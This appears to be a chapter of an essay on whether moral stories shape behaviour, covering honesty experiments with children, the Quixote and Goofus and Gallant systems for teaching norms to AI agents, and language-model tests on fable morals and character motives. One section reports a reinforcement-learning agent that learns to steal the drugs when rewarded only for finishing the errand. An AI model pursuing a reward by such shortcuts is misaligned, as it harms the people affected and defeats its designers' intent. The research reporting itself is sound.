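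Readers can also identify with a character without imitating how the character's story ends. Thorson tells of Philip Moritz, who was close to suicide and thought of himself as a second Werther. He changed his mind, went to find Goethe, and wrote a book about his own unhappy love.

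## George Washington and the cherry tree: moral tales tested on children

Researchers studying *Werther* and *13 Reasons Why* looked for imitation that the storytellers had not wanted. Didactic tales are openly meant to be imitated, and psychologists can test their effect by experiment because a child's lie about a toy does little harm. In *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (2014), Lee, Talwar and colleagues read stories to 268 Canadian children aged three to seven, most of whom had just broken a rule.

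### The toy behind the child's back

Each child sat facing away from a table and guessed what each of two toys was from its sound, such as a duck's quack. The experimenter then put down a third toy, played music that gave no clue to what it was, and told the child not to turn around while she fetched a storybook from her car. Hidden cameras showed that 198 of the children (74%) peeked during the minute she was away. She came back without knowing whether the child had peeked, covered the toy and read a short picture book aloud.

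Sixty children heard "Pinocchio", about a puppet whose nose grows when he lies. Another 62 heard "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", in which a shepherd boy raises so many false alarms that nobody comes when a real wolf eats him and his sheep. Sixty more heard a story in which the young George Washington admits to cutting down his father's cherry tree, and his father praises him for his honesty. (The episode is almost certainly an invention. Mason Locke Weems, an early biographer, published it after Washington's death.) The remaining 86 children heard "The Tortoise and the Hare", which is not about lying.

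The experimenter then asked whether it was OK to tell lies. Depending on the story, she said she wanted the child to be like George Washington, or not to be like Pinocchio or the shepherd boy, and got the child to agree to tell the truth. Children who had heard about the tortoise also agreed to tell the truth, but she gave them no character to copy or avoid. She then asked the children whether they had peeked.

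Lee and colleagues predicted that all three moral stories would work. Kang Lee told Madhusoodanan (2014), for *How George Washington Can Inspire Honesty In Kids*, that he had expected the wolf story to work best because it threatens children with death. But only the Washington story produced significantly more confessions than the control story. Lee and colleagues' paper gives the confession rates only in a bar chart. *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* (Sai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), apparently citing this experiment, gives rates of 50% after the Washington story and around 30% after the control.

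Lee and colleagues call the effect modest and say that lying decreased by about 18%. They also write that children who heard about Washington were "more than three times less likely to lie", which makes the effect sound larger because the figure is an odds ratio (3.13, with an interval from 1.42 to 6.92). The odds of lying are the number of children who lied divided by the number who confessed. If lying falls from 70% to 50%, the odds fall by more than half, from 2.3 to 1, but the share of children who lie falls by less than a third.

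### Praise, or someone to copy

In a follow-up, 60 more children heard a changed version in which George denies cutting down the tree. His father finds out, takes away his axe and says he is very disappointed. The children who heard this version did not confess significantly more often, in the statistical sense, than the control group. Lee and colleagues concluded that praising honesty probably works better than showing the negative consequences of lying.

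There are two problems with this. First, the paper compares each story with the control tale but reports no direct comparison between the two Washington stories, or between Washington and Pinocchio. One story can differ significantly from the control while another does not, even when the two hardly differ from each other. Only about 45 children in each moral-story group had peeked, so chance could easily move a confession rate by 15 percentage points. Second, the paper describes the follow-up's procedure as otherwise identical. Taken literally, this means the experimenter still asked children to be like George Washington, even though he lied in this version of the story.

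The new ending also removes George's confession, not only his father's praise. In the original, George has done something forbidden, an adult confronts him and he owns up. A child who has just peeked is in almost exactly that situation, so the story shows the child what to do next. Nobody confesses in "Pinocchio" or "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" either, as the experimenters told them. Children who heard the original may have been copying George, whether or not they cared about his father's praise. A version in which George confesses and his father says nothing would separate the two explanations.

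### Later experiments

Sai and colleagues compared positive and negative stories directly, using Chinese stories and 108 children aged five and six, all of whom had peeked. After a story in which a boy admits to picking his uncle's flowers and is praised, 36.1% confessed, significantly more than the 13.9% who did so after a story about a punished liar or the 8.3% after a neutral story. This is better evidence that the two kinds of story differ in their effect, but it doesn't establish why, because the stories also differ in content. The liar falsely boasts that he has found a way to peel walnuts, while the boy who picked the flowers admits a misdeed, as the children had to do.

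The experimenter in Sai's study did not tell the children to be like the hero. Ding, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether such encouragement matters, because children often struggle to see how a story applies to their own lives. In *An assessment of when moral stories promote children's honesty*, they found with 383 children aged three to six that positive stories promoted honesty only with this encouragement. Sai's result suggests that it is not always necessary, perhaps because picking flowers and peeking were so similar.

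Other results are mixed too. *Promoting Honesty* (Talwar, Yachison and Leduc, 2016) tested whether children would lie to cover for someone else. Sai and colleagues cite it as one of two Canadian studies in which positive stories made children more truthful. They also cite a Romanian experiment in which neither positive nor negative stories had an effect. In Singapore, animal fables affected honesty at ages three and four but not at five and six, according to NUS's *Tails of truth* (2025). Sai and colleagues attribute the older children's result to a comparison condition that also produced many confessions.

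Liang, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour*, repeated Lee's experiment with 160 Chinese children aged 7 to 11. They classed 79.2% as honest after the Washington story and 42.6% after the control. These figures include children who had not peeked and truthfully said so, so they are not confession rates. The children heard a story only after deciding whether to peek, so a group that happened to contain more obedient children would look more honest whichever story it heard. The paper also gives two different figures for honesty in the same control group, 42.6% and 28.1%.

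A study in Turkey found the opposite of Lee's result. In *Do Stories About Lying and Honesty Reduce Lie-Telling Behaviors in Children?*, Aydin (2024) told stories to children aged four and five before leaving them alone with the toy. Only "Pinocchio" reduced lying significantly compared with no story, and it also did better than a story praising honesty. A warning may be more useful to a child who has not yet done anything wrong. "Pinocchio" may even have stopped some children from peeking. Aydin's rules for classifying answers cover children who confessed and children who denied peeking but correctly named the toy, but they don't make clear how the study treated children who never looked.

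A story about a child who is praised for owning up probably does make some young children more willing to confess. But at least half of the children who had peeked still lied in both Lee's and Sai's experiments. Both teams questioned the children within minutes of the story, and neither checked whether they were more honest the following week.

### The raccoon who learned to share

In a 2018 study, Larsen, Lee and Ganea tested whether the species of a story's hero affects how much children share. Children heard either *Little Raccoon Learns to Share* or a version with people in place of the animals, and could give away stickers before and after the story. According to the University of Toronto's *Choosing Dora over Franklin*, those who heard the human version gave more afterwards, and those who heard the animal version gave fewer. Most of the children did not think the animals had human characteristics,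 but those who did gave more after hearing about the raccoon. Children who see no likeness between themselves and a raccoon may not realise that the story's lesson applies to them.

Russell and Cain, in *The Animals in Moral Tales*, tried to replicate this with 179 British children aged three to seven. Their four books had either animal or human characters and were about either sharing or being busy. In the busy version, the selfish raccoon whose favourite word is "mine" becomes an active one whose favourite word is "busy". Children in all four groups gave slightly more stickers after the story, on average 2.5 out of ten instead of 2.0. The rise was largest after the human sharing story, at about one sticker, but children varied so much that this was not significant.

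The sharing theme made a statistically significant difference in only one of three analyses. In that analysis, children gave 0.64 more stickers after sharing stories than after busy ones, roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. By the formula used earlier for experiments on adult readers, an experiment with groups of about 90 can reliably detect only differences at least twice that size. Russell and Cain's result is therefore evidence against a large effect of sharing stories, but not against a small one.

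Before the second round of sharing, the children retold the story from a wordless copy of the book. Of the 171 with usable retellings, 87% mentioned the theme of sharing at least once, but how often they mentioned it was unrelated to how many stickers they gave. *Can Reading Personalized Storybooks to Children Increase Their Prosocial Behavior?* (Kruse, Faller and Read, 2020) similarly found that children retold stories about sharing in more detail than a control story but did not share more, even when the book was personalised for them.

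Russell and Cain suggest that retelling may have weakened the effect by making children concentrate on remembering events. Earlier research by the psychologist Darcia Narvaez offers some support for this. In 1999 she and her colleagues asked primary-school children and university students to identify the themes of moral stories and to recognise the same themes in other stories. The children did much worse than the adults, even after the researchers allowed for differences in reading comprehension. Russell and Cain cite her work as evidence that children before adolescence focus mainly on a story's concrete events and often miss its intended meaning. For example, a child could follow every event in the cherry tree story and decide that it is about looking after trees.

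### Chaucer's rooster and the cherry tree

Adults can also find the wrong moral, or too many. Landy observed that readers of Chaucer's *Nun's Priest's Tale* keep the moral about pride, which they already believed, and drop the one about dreams. The text gives them little reason to choose this way. The narrator blames the rooster's arrogance for his capture by the fox, but he also blames the hen for dismissing the rooster's dream. The rooster himself cites several prophetic dreams from the Bible, which Chaucer's audience took very seriously.

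The priest himself offers many morals that cannot all be true, including that murder will always come to light, that nobody can escape destiny, and that joy always ends in sorrow. If destiny controlled everything, there would be little point in blaming the rooster for carelessness. Landy reads the tale as a parody of didactic stories, showing how easily people can attach an edifying lesson to almost any plot. Critics have not learned even this from the tale, and still find serious lessons in it.

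The honesty experiments support part of this argument. Most children old enough to follow these stories have heard many times that lying is wrong, so the moral of the Washington story was probably not new to them. If the story had taught a new belief, it should have helped the youngest children most, but Lee and colleagues found no sign that its effect depended on age. Only about a dozen children of each age heard it, though, so the study could have missed a difference. The negative stories may also have suggested an unintended moral. Sai and colleagues think children may fear getting into trouble if they confess, and a child who has just peeked could reasonably conclude from a story about punishment that it is safer to keep quiet.

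But the experiments also show a limit to Landy's argument that stories are poor at converting people to new moral beliefs. The Pinocchio and Washington stories illustrate the same moral, but only the Washington story made the Canadian children more honest. A story can therefore change what someone does without changing what they believe is right. A child who already believes in honesty may only need an example of how to own up.

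Landy also limits his claim to stories acting "by themselves". He thinks "institutions of reading" strongly influence how a story affects people, and in these experiments the institution was an adult who chose the book, read it aloud and usually explained whom to copy. Ding's finding that stories failed without encouragement fits his view closely. Children may also have learned something true about the adult from the choice of story. Landy says a made-up plot cannot prove anything about the world, but a child could still infer that a woman who reads the cherry tree story will be pleased by a confession.

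Sai and colleagues have some evidence that this is not the whole explanation. In a second experiment, the experimenter told children, without a story first, that she would be happy if they told the truth. Of those who had peeked, 14.3% confessed, compared with 37.1% of the peekers who heard the same words after the positive story. The comparison is imperfect because the children without a story also had a shorter session and less time with her. Still, the example of the boy with the flowers seems to have made children more likely to confess than the adult's promise alone did.

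### A rule remembered and a situation read

Didactic tales have practical advantages over literary fiction. They take a few minutes to tell, and a parent can repeat one until the child knows it by heart. They are also clear because they leave things out. The cherry tree story has one misdeed, one question and one answer, so the listener does not have to work out which details matter, as a reader of *The Golden Bowl* must on nearly every page.

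The honesty experiments removed the same difficulty, because the experimenter raised the subject of lying, named a character and asked a direct question. The child had nothing to notice and needed only to remember a rule and find the courage to follow it. That is a moral achievement for a four-year-old, but it does not require moral perception. By contrast, most of the experiments on adults and literary fiction measured how well people read feelings, and very few measured what people did. The two bodies of research therefore cannot show which kind of story is better for moral education.

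They do suggest that the two kinds are good for different things. A memorable rule helps most when a child knows what is right but is tempted not to do it, as with the toy. Repeating the rule could also help a child recognise simple cases, because someone who has never heard of honesty has less reason to notice a lie. But a rule gives little guidance when something else matters more. A child who unwraps an ugly jumper while her grandmother watches could follow Washington's example and say exactly what she thinks of it. Emma's joke at Box Hill was more or less true, and even Mr Knightley agrees that Miss Bates is ridiculous. A reader who had learned only to tell the truth would find nothing wrong with the joke.

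## Quixote and Goofus and Gallant: early systems that learned norms from stories

The tale of George Washington and the cherry tree also appears in an early proposal for teaching values to machines. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, argued that nobody could program a complete set of human values by hand. No manual lists these values, but every society has stories, and their protagonists usually act on values that the society holds. In *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, Riedl (2016) proposed "machine enculturation", in which computers would learn customs and values from fables, novels and films.

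Computers at the time could not reliably understand such stories. Published stories also leave out what their readers already know. A newspaper reports what was unusual about a bank robbery and skips what all robberies have in common, so a program that learned only from newspapers would not learn how a robbery usually happens. Riedl and his colleague Brent Harrison therefore began with simple stories in which people describe one familiar event step by step. They called their system Quixote and presented it in *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016). They hoped it would lead to machines that learn a culture's unstated values by reading.

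### From many short accounts to a plot graph

An earlier Georgia Tech program, Scheherazade, prepared the stories. Researchers paid people online to describe how a situation such as a bank robbery usually goes, using simple sentences with one verb each and no pronouns. Scheherazade grouped sentences with similar meanings, treated each group as one event, and discarded sentences that fitted no group. It then compared pairs of events to determine which event had to come first and which pairs never occurred in the same story.

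The result is a plot graph, which has three parts. *E* is the set of events. *P* is a set of pairs *x* → *y*, meaning that *x* must happen at some point before *y*. *M* is a set of pairs of events that exclude each other. Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, give a plot graph for fetching medicine from a pharmacy. Every story begins with leaving the house and ends with going home. The shopper can visit the bank and a doctor in either order, and buys either strong drugs or weak ones but not both.

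This graph allows 213 different stories. Harrison and Riedl drew it by hand, so their pharmacy experiment tested how Quixote uses a plot graph, not whether crowdsourced stories produce a good one.

### The errand to the pharmacy

The experiment took place in a simulated town with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. An agent (a program that chooses actions) had to bring home some drugs. The strong drugs were preferable but required a prescription, and a medical examination failed to produce one a quarter of the time. The agent could also steal money and drugs.

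Agents of this kind learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The program estimates how many points it will earn in total after taking each action in each situation. It corrects these estimates as it practises, in this case over 200,000 attempts, and eventually chooses the actions with the highest estimates. If it earns points only for getting home with the drugs, it will tend to steal them, because stealing takes the fewest actions.

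Quixote adds points for following the story. It first arranges all the stories that the plot graph allows into a branching tree, in which stories with the same beginning share a branch. The agent earns points only for an event that continues its current branch. Without this rule, an agent that earned points for entering a building could walk in and out of it forever. The number of points for an event *e* depends on how many of the stories include it:

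points(*e*) = 10 × (stories containing *e* ÷ all stories)

The agent loses one point for any other step. If half the stories include buying the strong drugs, buying them earns five points. The agent must ask for the drugs first, which loses it one point, so it gains four overall. If it takes the drugs without asking, it loses one point. An agent trained this way went to the clinic for a prescription, withdrew money from the bank, bought the strong drugs and went home. When the clinic gave it no prescription, it went to the bank and then tried the doctor's office. When that failed too, it bought the weak drugs.

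In *Learning from Stories*, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl showed people replays of this agent next to replays of an agent that had earned points only for bringing the drugs home. In 108 comparisons, viewers found the Quixote agent more humanlike 74 times and the other agent 20 times, with 14 ties. This doesn't show that viewers thought the Quixote agent behaved more morally, since people sometimes steal. Viewers also compared it with a third agent, which copied how human players had done the errand, and preferred the third agent 42 times to 14, with 35 ties. This may be because the third agent kept trying to get a prescription before going to the bank, while the Quixote agent went to the bank between attempts to save steps.

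The researchers also deleted single events from the stories. Most deletions made no difference, but the agent went back to stealing when the deleted event was withdrawing money, buying strong drugs or buying weak drugs. In the example above, asking and paying would now cost two points, and stealing would still cost one. A similar problem arose when software matched the story's events to the agent's actions by comparing their wording. It matched "buy strong drugs" both to purchasing the drugs and to picking them up, and the agent just picked them up unless purchasing earned enough extra points.

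The agent had therefore learned one acceptable way to run one errand. It had not learned that stealing is wrong, even in the limited sense of avoiding theft when the points changed. It lacked even a moral vocabulary, since it had no word for theft, and it needed no moral perception because the researchers had already decided which actions mattered.

### Acting out a robbery

Georgia Tech's press release (2016) said that Quixote would earn its reward whenever it acted like a story's protagonist rather than the antagonist. This works only if somebody picks a story with the right protagonist. In a second paper that year, *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) used 60 crowdsourced accounts of a bank robbery whose main character is John, the robber. In one, John shows his gun to Sally, the bank teller, demands the money and leaves with it. Sally calls the police, who catch him, and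 a court convicts him.

Without stories, and with points only for John leaving with the money, the program had John walk in, open the cash register and walk out without speaking to anyone. With the stories, it learned to have the characters act out a recognisable robbery. Harrison and Riedl wanted this because they were looking for an easier way to create characters for video games. But they used essentially the same method that had produced the honest shopper, which awards points for doing what people in such stories usually do, whether that is paying or pulling out a gun.

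The robber's punishment does not correct this. A human reader may take John's arrest as a reason not to rob banks, but Quixote gives points for an arrest, as it does for any other event that advances the plot. When the researchers required a very close match between the wording of events and actions, the software found no match for anything the police did, so the program learned a robbery without police. When the researchers accepted looser matches, the program earned points for several unrelated events by having John show Sally his gun.

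In an interview for Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), Riedl responded to the worry that a system would learn from fiction's bad examples. He said that antiheroes are a small minority in a society's fiction as a whole, and that a learning system picks up what it encounters most often, which tends to be what the society cherishes. He added that villains usually get what they deserve, so a machine should in theory be able to learn that some behaviour ends badly. He opposed choosing only edifying stories because this could unintentionally reinforce some behaviour.

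Riedl's own account of storytelling makes this less convincing. If stories leave out what everybody takes for granted, what appears most often in fiction may be a poor guide to what people value. Crime novels contain many murders and few scenes of people paying for their shopping. He could reply that stories repeat the same values even when their events are unusual, since most crime novels present murder as wrong. That is probably true, but to learn from this a machine would have to recognise that the murder is presented as wrong, and Quixote counted only events.

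Riedl chose the name because Don Quixote learns his values from stories about knights and then tries to live by them. In Cervantes's novel this goes badly, and few parents would want a child to copy its protagonist. Quixote knows the language of chivalry by heart but is poor at seeing what is in front of him, and he attacks windmills because he takes them for giants.

### A comic that supplies its own labels

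One way round the problem is to use stories in which the good and bad characters always keep the same roles. *Goofus and Gallant*, a comic in the American children's magazine *Highlights*, has taught manners this way since the 1940s. Each strip shows two boys in the same everyday situation, with Gallant behaving properly and Goofus misbehaving.

In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) used the comic to train a classifier, a program that sorts sentences into categories. The team, which included Riedl and Harrison, took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017. They labelled everything Gallant did as normative (in keeping with social norms) and everything Goofus did as non-normative, and replaced the boys' names with pronouns. They trained the classifier on half the sentences and tested it on the other half.

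The team compared four models. BERT and XLNet were language models that had already learned from a large amount of ordinary text, while the BiLSTM and DPCNN were smaller networks without comparable pretraining. The team then tested all four on new texts, first without further training and then after some training on those texts. 555 sentences came from *Plotto*, a 1920s handbook of plots for writers, after the team had removed overtly racist or misogynistic plots. Another 445 came from summaries of science fiction films and series such as *Star Wars* and *Doctor Who*. Online workers labelled these sentences, and the team kept only those on which the workers largely or wholly agreed.

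The table gives the percentage of sentences each model classified correctly. The last row shows what a program would score by always choosing the more common label. This score can be calculated from the other statistics in the paper.

| Model | Comic | *Plotto*, no further training | *Plotto*, further training | Science fiction, no further training | Science fiction, further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
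| BiLSTM | 68.7 | 63.6 | 73.7 | 51.1 | 64.1 |
| DPCNN | 75.4 | 52.5 | 74.8 | 52.1 | 64.6 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 74.1 | 83.8 | 65.0 | 87.4 |
| XLNet | 84.6 | 54.3 | 83.8 | 73.1 | 83.9 |
| Always the more common label | about 51 | about 74 | about 74 | about 63 | about 63 |

On the comic, BERT beat a group of 20 people, who agreed with the official labels 81.8% of the time. The people had not seen hundreds of labelled examples first, so BERT's advantage may mean only that it had learned the comic's conventions better. Before training on the comic, BERT scored 61.4%. After training, it did much better than the smaller networks trained on the same 690 or so sentences, so much of what it used must have come from pretraining. Training on the comic may have mainly taught it which distinction the researchers wanted.

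BERT's 74.1% on *Plotto* is no better than always giving the same answer, as the last row of the table shows, so the models' transfer to the new texts is less impressive than Frazier and colleagues say. BERT's answers were still related to the right ones, with a correlation of 0.34 on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect classification scores 1. XLNet's 73.1% on science fiction is a clearer success, about ten points above the last row. The workers who labelled these texts also had a slightly different task, because they were told to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising, and cruelty may not surprise anyone in a story about a villain.

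The classifier's biggest weakness is that it judges one sentence at a time. Emma's remark to Miss Bates would look harmless on its own, since it only mentions a limit of three. The context that makes it cruel is in other sentences, some of them many chapters earlier. The comic avoids this problem by putting the whole offence in a single panel. Frazier and colleagues acknowledge the missing context. They also point out that the comic reflects American norms, and that anyone could swap the labels and train a model to prefer Goofus.

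### Steering an agent with the comic

Researchers can use a classifier's verdicts to influence what another program does. *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (2020) examined whether the Goofus and Gallant classifier could help fine-tune GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Later work by some of the same researchers reports that it reduced the amount of non-normative text GPT-2 wrote.

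Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, applied the classifier to agents in three small text games. In one, the agent is a superhero who has to stop a bank robbery. It can beat up an informant and shoot the robber, or do the informant a favour and persuade the robber to surrender. The researchers made the violent route shorter, so an agent that earned points only for finishing would learn to take it.

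Al Nahian and colleagues first considered adding points for good behaviour to the points for the task, but the balance was hard to get right because too few leave the agent violent and too many can distract it from the task. They had more success with policy shaping. The agent learns the task from its usual points, and at each step the classifier's output changes the ranking of the available actions, which makes the agent less likely to choose bad ones. They report that these agents could still do their tasks and behaved more normatively and altruistically than agents trained on the task alone.

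This goes further than Quixote, because nobody had to write stories about superheroes. The classifier had learned from stories about children sharing toys and tidying rooms, and this training was of some use when the game involved a bank robbery. But the classifier judged descriptions of actions, and Al Nahian and colleagues found that the wording could greatly affect the result. To avoid choosing the wording themselves, they hired 50 people to write the descriptions. The game also gave the agent a list of possible actions at each location. If "help your teammates" is on the list, the agent does not have to notice that a teammate needs help, which is the part of the task that requires moral perception.

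### Naming the principle

A label of good or bad does not explain what was wrong. For *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories* (2022), Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues therefore asked people which social principle each of 772 *Goofus and Gallant* panels upheld or violated. They sorted the free-form answers into 13 categories, such as politeness, patience and cleanliness, and trained models to predict the category.

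The better model, which used a written description of the picture instead of the picture, was right 32% of the time. Always answering "friendliness" would have scored 17%. A separate group of people, who chose from the same list for one panel of each kind, scored 14%. When the researchers merged the categories into eight, the model scored 35% and people scored 24%.

The model did not necessarily understand manners better than people, whose low scores suggest that many panels had no single right answer. In one panel, a boy at a salad bar puts food on the plate of a boy on crutches, which could show helpfulness, friendliness or respect. People mostly agreed with the comic about who had behaved well but disagreed about which word to use for it. A model trained to give the official word has learned some moral vocabulary, but in this case people don't share that vocabulary.

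For a later paper on the same comic, *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers chose labels from 27 principles but agreed only moderately. The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, label each panel five times, kept its most frequent answers and asked people to check them. This made the labels more consistent, but a model can repeat the same doubtful answer five times. It also meant that a model was identifying the principles in a comic originally meant to teach values to machines.

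Another dataset, *Moral Stories*, which Denis Emelin and colleagues released in 2020, supplied more of the context that single sentences lack. It has 12,000 seven-sentence stories by crowd workers. Each story states a norm, a situation and what the character wants, then gives a good action and a bad one, each with its consequence. The norms are much more specific than "politeness"; one is "It is wrong to disparage a classmate". The stories can give a model practice in connecting an action with its motive and results. But the first sentence states the norm, so the model gets no practice in working out which norm applies, much like the children whom an experimenter reminded about lying before asking whether they had peeked.

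### What language models changed

In February 2016 Riedl told the Atlanta radio station WABE, in *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values*, that artificial intelligence could not yet truly understand novels and films. The stories his team used were more like explanations, with clear right and wrong answers. Much of Quixote's design, including the one-verb sentences, the plot graph and the matching of events to actions, was there because the program could not read ordinary prose.

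Language models have made most of this unnecessary. In *Story Morals*, Hobson, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 stories and asked for their morals. Current models can also discuss the motives of characters in long novels, though this doesn't show how much they notice without a prompt. Pretraining comes fairly close to Riedl's long-term plan of giving a machine the fiction of a whole society without selecting good examples.

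However, pretraining does not treat protagonists the way he expected. Quixote awarded points for following the plot, and the comic marked every action as Gallant's or Goofus's. Pretraining does neither, so developers have to steer the assistant towards the right characters by other means. Some now use stories written specially for training.

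## Fables and buried details: whether language models grasp morals and motives

Pretraining data includes thousands of stories, along with reviews, study guides and readers' comments on them. To find out what a language model has learned from this material, researchers ask it for the moral of a fable, the motives of a character or the morally relevant facts in a situation. These tasks don't all test the same ability. A request for the moral implies that the story has one, and a question about motives identifies the character to watch. Moral perception means noticing such things unprompted, so tests measure it directly when they bury the relevant facts among irrelevant ones.

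### The wolf and the crane

In one of Aesop's fables, a wolf with a bone stuck in his throat promises a reward to anyone who pulls it out. A crane puts her head in his mouth, removes the bone and asks for her reward. The wolf calls her ungrateful, since she got her head back unharmed. The moral is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked." *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) gave language models this fable and 708 other short tales, mostly from the Western tradition, each with five possible morals, one of them correct.

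The four wrong answers are meant to catch a model that matches surface details. One is the real moral of another fable with similar characters. The second is a moral from a different fable with a trait from this one inserted, such as "ungrateful". GPT-4o wrote the other two, one from the characters' traits alone and one from the opening of the story. "Desperation can turn foes into allies" looks like the one based on the opening, because it fits the wolf's plea for help but not what he does afterwards.

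Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model tested, chose the right moral 84.8% of the time and GPT-4o 84.0%, where guessing would score 20%. The three smallest models scored between 28% and 47%. For nearly every model, the most common mistake was choosing the moral based on the fable's opening. Two people also answered each question, mainly to help the researchers find and fix ambiguous ones, and 152 fables needed a new moral or a new wrong answer. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are out of date, but the altered versions of the test help interpret later scores.

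In one alteration, the researchers swapped characters, so the mountain that groans in labour and produces a mouse became a volcano that produces a rat. This lowered GPT-4o's score by less than two points. Adding an empty sentence such as "A fact is a fact" at each end of the story, along with wrong morals that matched the added sentences, lowered it by about eight. With every alteration combined, it scored 71.7%. The added sentences might mislead people too, since a fable's moral usually comes in its last sentence.

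The models did much worse when the researchers replaced the right moral with "None of the other options". GPT-4o chose this answer only 30% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 17%. In another version, the models judged each moral true or false on its own. GPT-4o accepted 92% of the right morals but, judging by its other scores, also about a fifth of the wrong ones. Its accuracy was 81%, one point higher than a program would get by always answering "false", since four in five of the statements were false.

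Marcuzzo and colleagues say that even the best models contradicted themselves in roughly 20% of cases. For GPT-4o, that figure is the share of its mistakes in the "none" version where it chose a moral it had called false in the other version. The share for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 38%. In the rest of its mistakes, GPT-4o chose a moral it had also called true, so most of its mistakes came from accepting too many morals. Landy, who found several incompatible morals in Chaucer's tale of the rooster, might not count accepting several morals as a mistake.

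### Morals that most readers accept

Andrew Piper's group at McGill University, which took part in the 2024 study that asked GPT-4 for the morals of stories, no longer looks for one correct moral. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) point out that one reader of "The Ant and the Grasshopper" may conclude that hard work is rewarded, and another that those with plenty should share. They machine-translated plot summaries of 14 novels from different countries into 14 languages and asked three people per language for the moral of each. They also gave the task to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructing them to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country would.

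A German-speaking reader gave the moral of a Korean novel as "Fate takes strange paths." GPT-4o, answering as a Japanese speaker, gave it as "Self-sacrifice can bring great love." On average, the two models' morals resembled a person's moral more closely than another person's did. Readers consistently preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by people.

A model can achieve this by giving an answer near the middle of the range, which is a little like everyone's. The models' morals varied less between languages than people's did. For one story, the word "justice" appeared in 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals. The models also favoured widely shared values, such as security and benevolence, over power, achievement and pleasure. GPT-4o classified 36% of the human morals as expressing none of ten standard values, compared with only 3% of the models' morals. Gemini's figures were 5% and 0.1%, so the size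 of the gap is uncertain. Still, the models put a recognised value into nearly every moral, while a remark about the strange paths of fate, for example, contains none. The models use moral vocabulary more fluently than people do, and readers seem to like that.

### What Mrs Bennet wants

Tests of motives grew out of research on theory of mind in children. In a classic item, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside, and the child has to say what the character thinks it contains. Models began to pass such tests several years ago. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) recounts that one study controversially concluded that either theory of mind had emerged spontaneously in the models or the tests had never measured it. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made small changes, such as making the bag transparent, and found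 that an OpenAI model of the time still expected the character to believe the label. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) quotes his conclusion that what these models have is "probably not Theory-of-Mind". The same book describes a study in which GPT-4 scored about ten points below people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models now match people on static tests of this kind.

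Novels are harder, because a character's motive may depend on something that happened 200 pages earlier. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Essence of Contextual Understanding in Theory of Mind*, wrote 1,035 questions about characters' beliefs, intentions, emotions and desires in 20 classic novels. They based the answers on notes that readers left in reading apps.

A scene from that novel illustrates such questions. Mrs Bennet makes her daughter Jane visit the Bingleys on horseback instead of in the carriage, saying that it looks like rain, so Jane will have to stay the night. The passage therefore explains why Jane may not have the carriage. To explain why Mrs Bennet wants her to stay, a reader has to remember that Mrs Bennet hopes one of her daughters will marry the rich Mr Bingley. Zhou and colleagues call a question direct if its answer appears in the passage, and indirect if it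 does not.

Eight people who had or were pursuing doctorates answered 150 of the questions in Chinese. Each question went to one person who had read the book and one who had not. Each question had four choices, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers. OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 reason step by step before answering.

| | Short passage | Longer passage | Longer passage, indirect questions only |
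|---|---|---|---|
| People who had read the book | 59.3 | 62.0 | 60.6 |
| People who had not | 41.3 | 48.7 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 47.3 | 42.0 | 37.5 |
| o1 | 51.3 | 43.3 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 40.2 |

People who knew the book did clearly better than all three models with the longer passage. With the short one, they beat DeepSeek-R1 by only five points, which could easily be chance on 150 questions. Even people who knew the book got about four in ten questions wrong. Some of the questions may have no single right answer, because the answers began as one reader's opinion. When the researchers checked 100 of the notes, they judged 13 open to interpretation and 7 inappropriate.

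More text helped both groups of people but not the models. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) cites a similar weakness in a benchmark on plot, setting and the passage of time in novels. None of the seven leading models tested performed stably beyond 64,000 tokens, which is roughly a third of *Emma*.

### Knowing the book by heart

These novels were almost certainly in the models' pretraining data, perhaps along with some of the same readers' comments. Remembering the book is fair in itself, since the people who had read it had the same advantage. In 76 of 100 answers that Zhou and colleagues examined, DeepSeek-R1 began by recalling the character's background or earlier events, as a good reader would. The problem arises when a model recalls someone else's interpretation and so doesn't need to form its own.

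In *Beyond Math*, Jiang and Ferraro (2024) tried to measure how much models rely on memory of the text. In one task, the model reads dialogue from a television series with the speakers' names removed and must identify who is talking. Telling models to answer purely from memory barely changed their scores, which suggests that they were already doing so. Telling them to use the characters' personalities and relationships instead lowered accuracy by about 10%.

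The researchers then changed the characters' names, so that Sheldon and Amy became Jie Zhang and Xiaoling Wang. Across six sets of tasks about characters, the models' accuracy fell by as much as 45%, while people's changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. Much of the models' original score must therefore have come from recognising the series. But the models may still have been able to infer motives. In the task with unnamed speakers, the name changes left them with only brief descriptions of the characters to go on, and in Zhou's study people who didn't know the characters did badly too.

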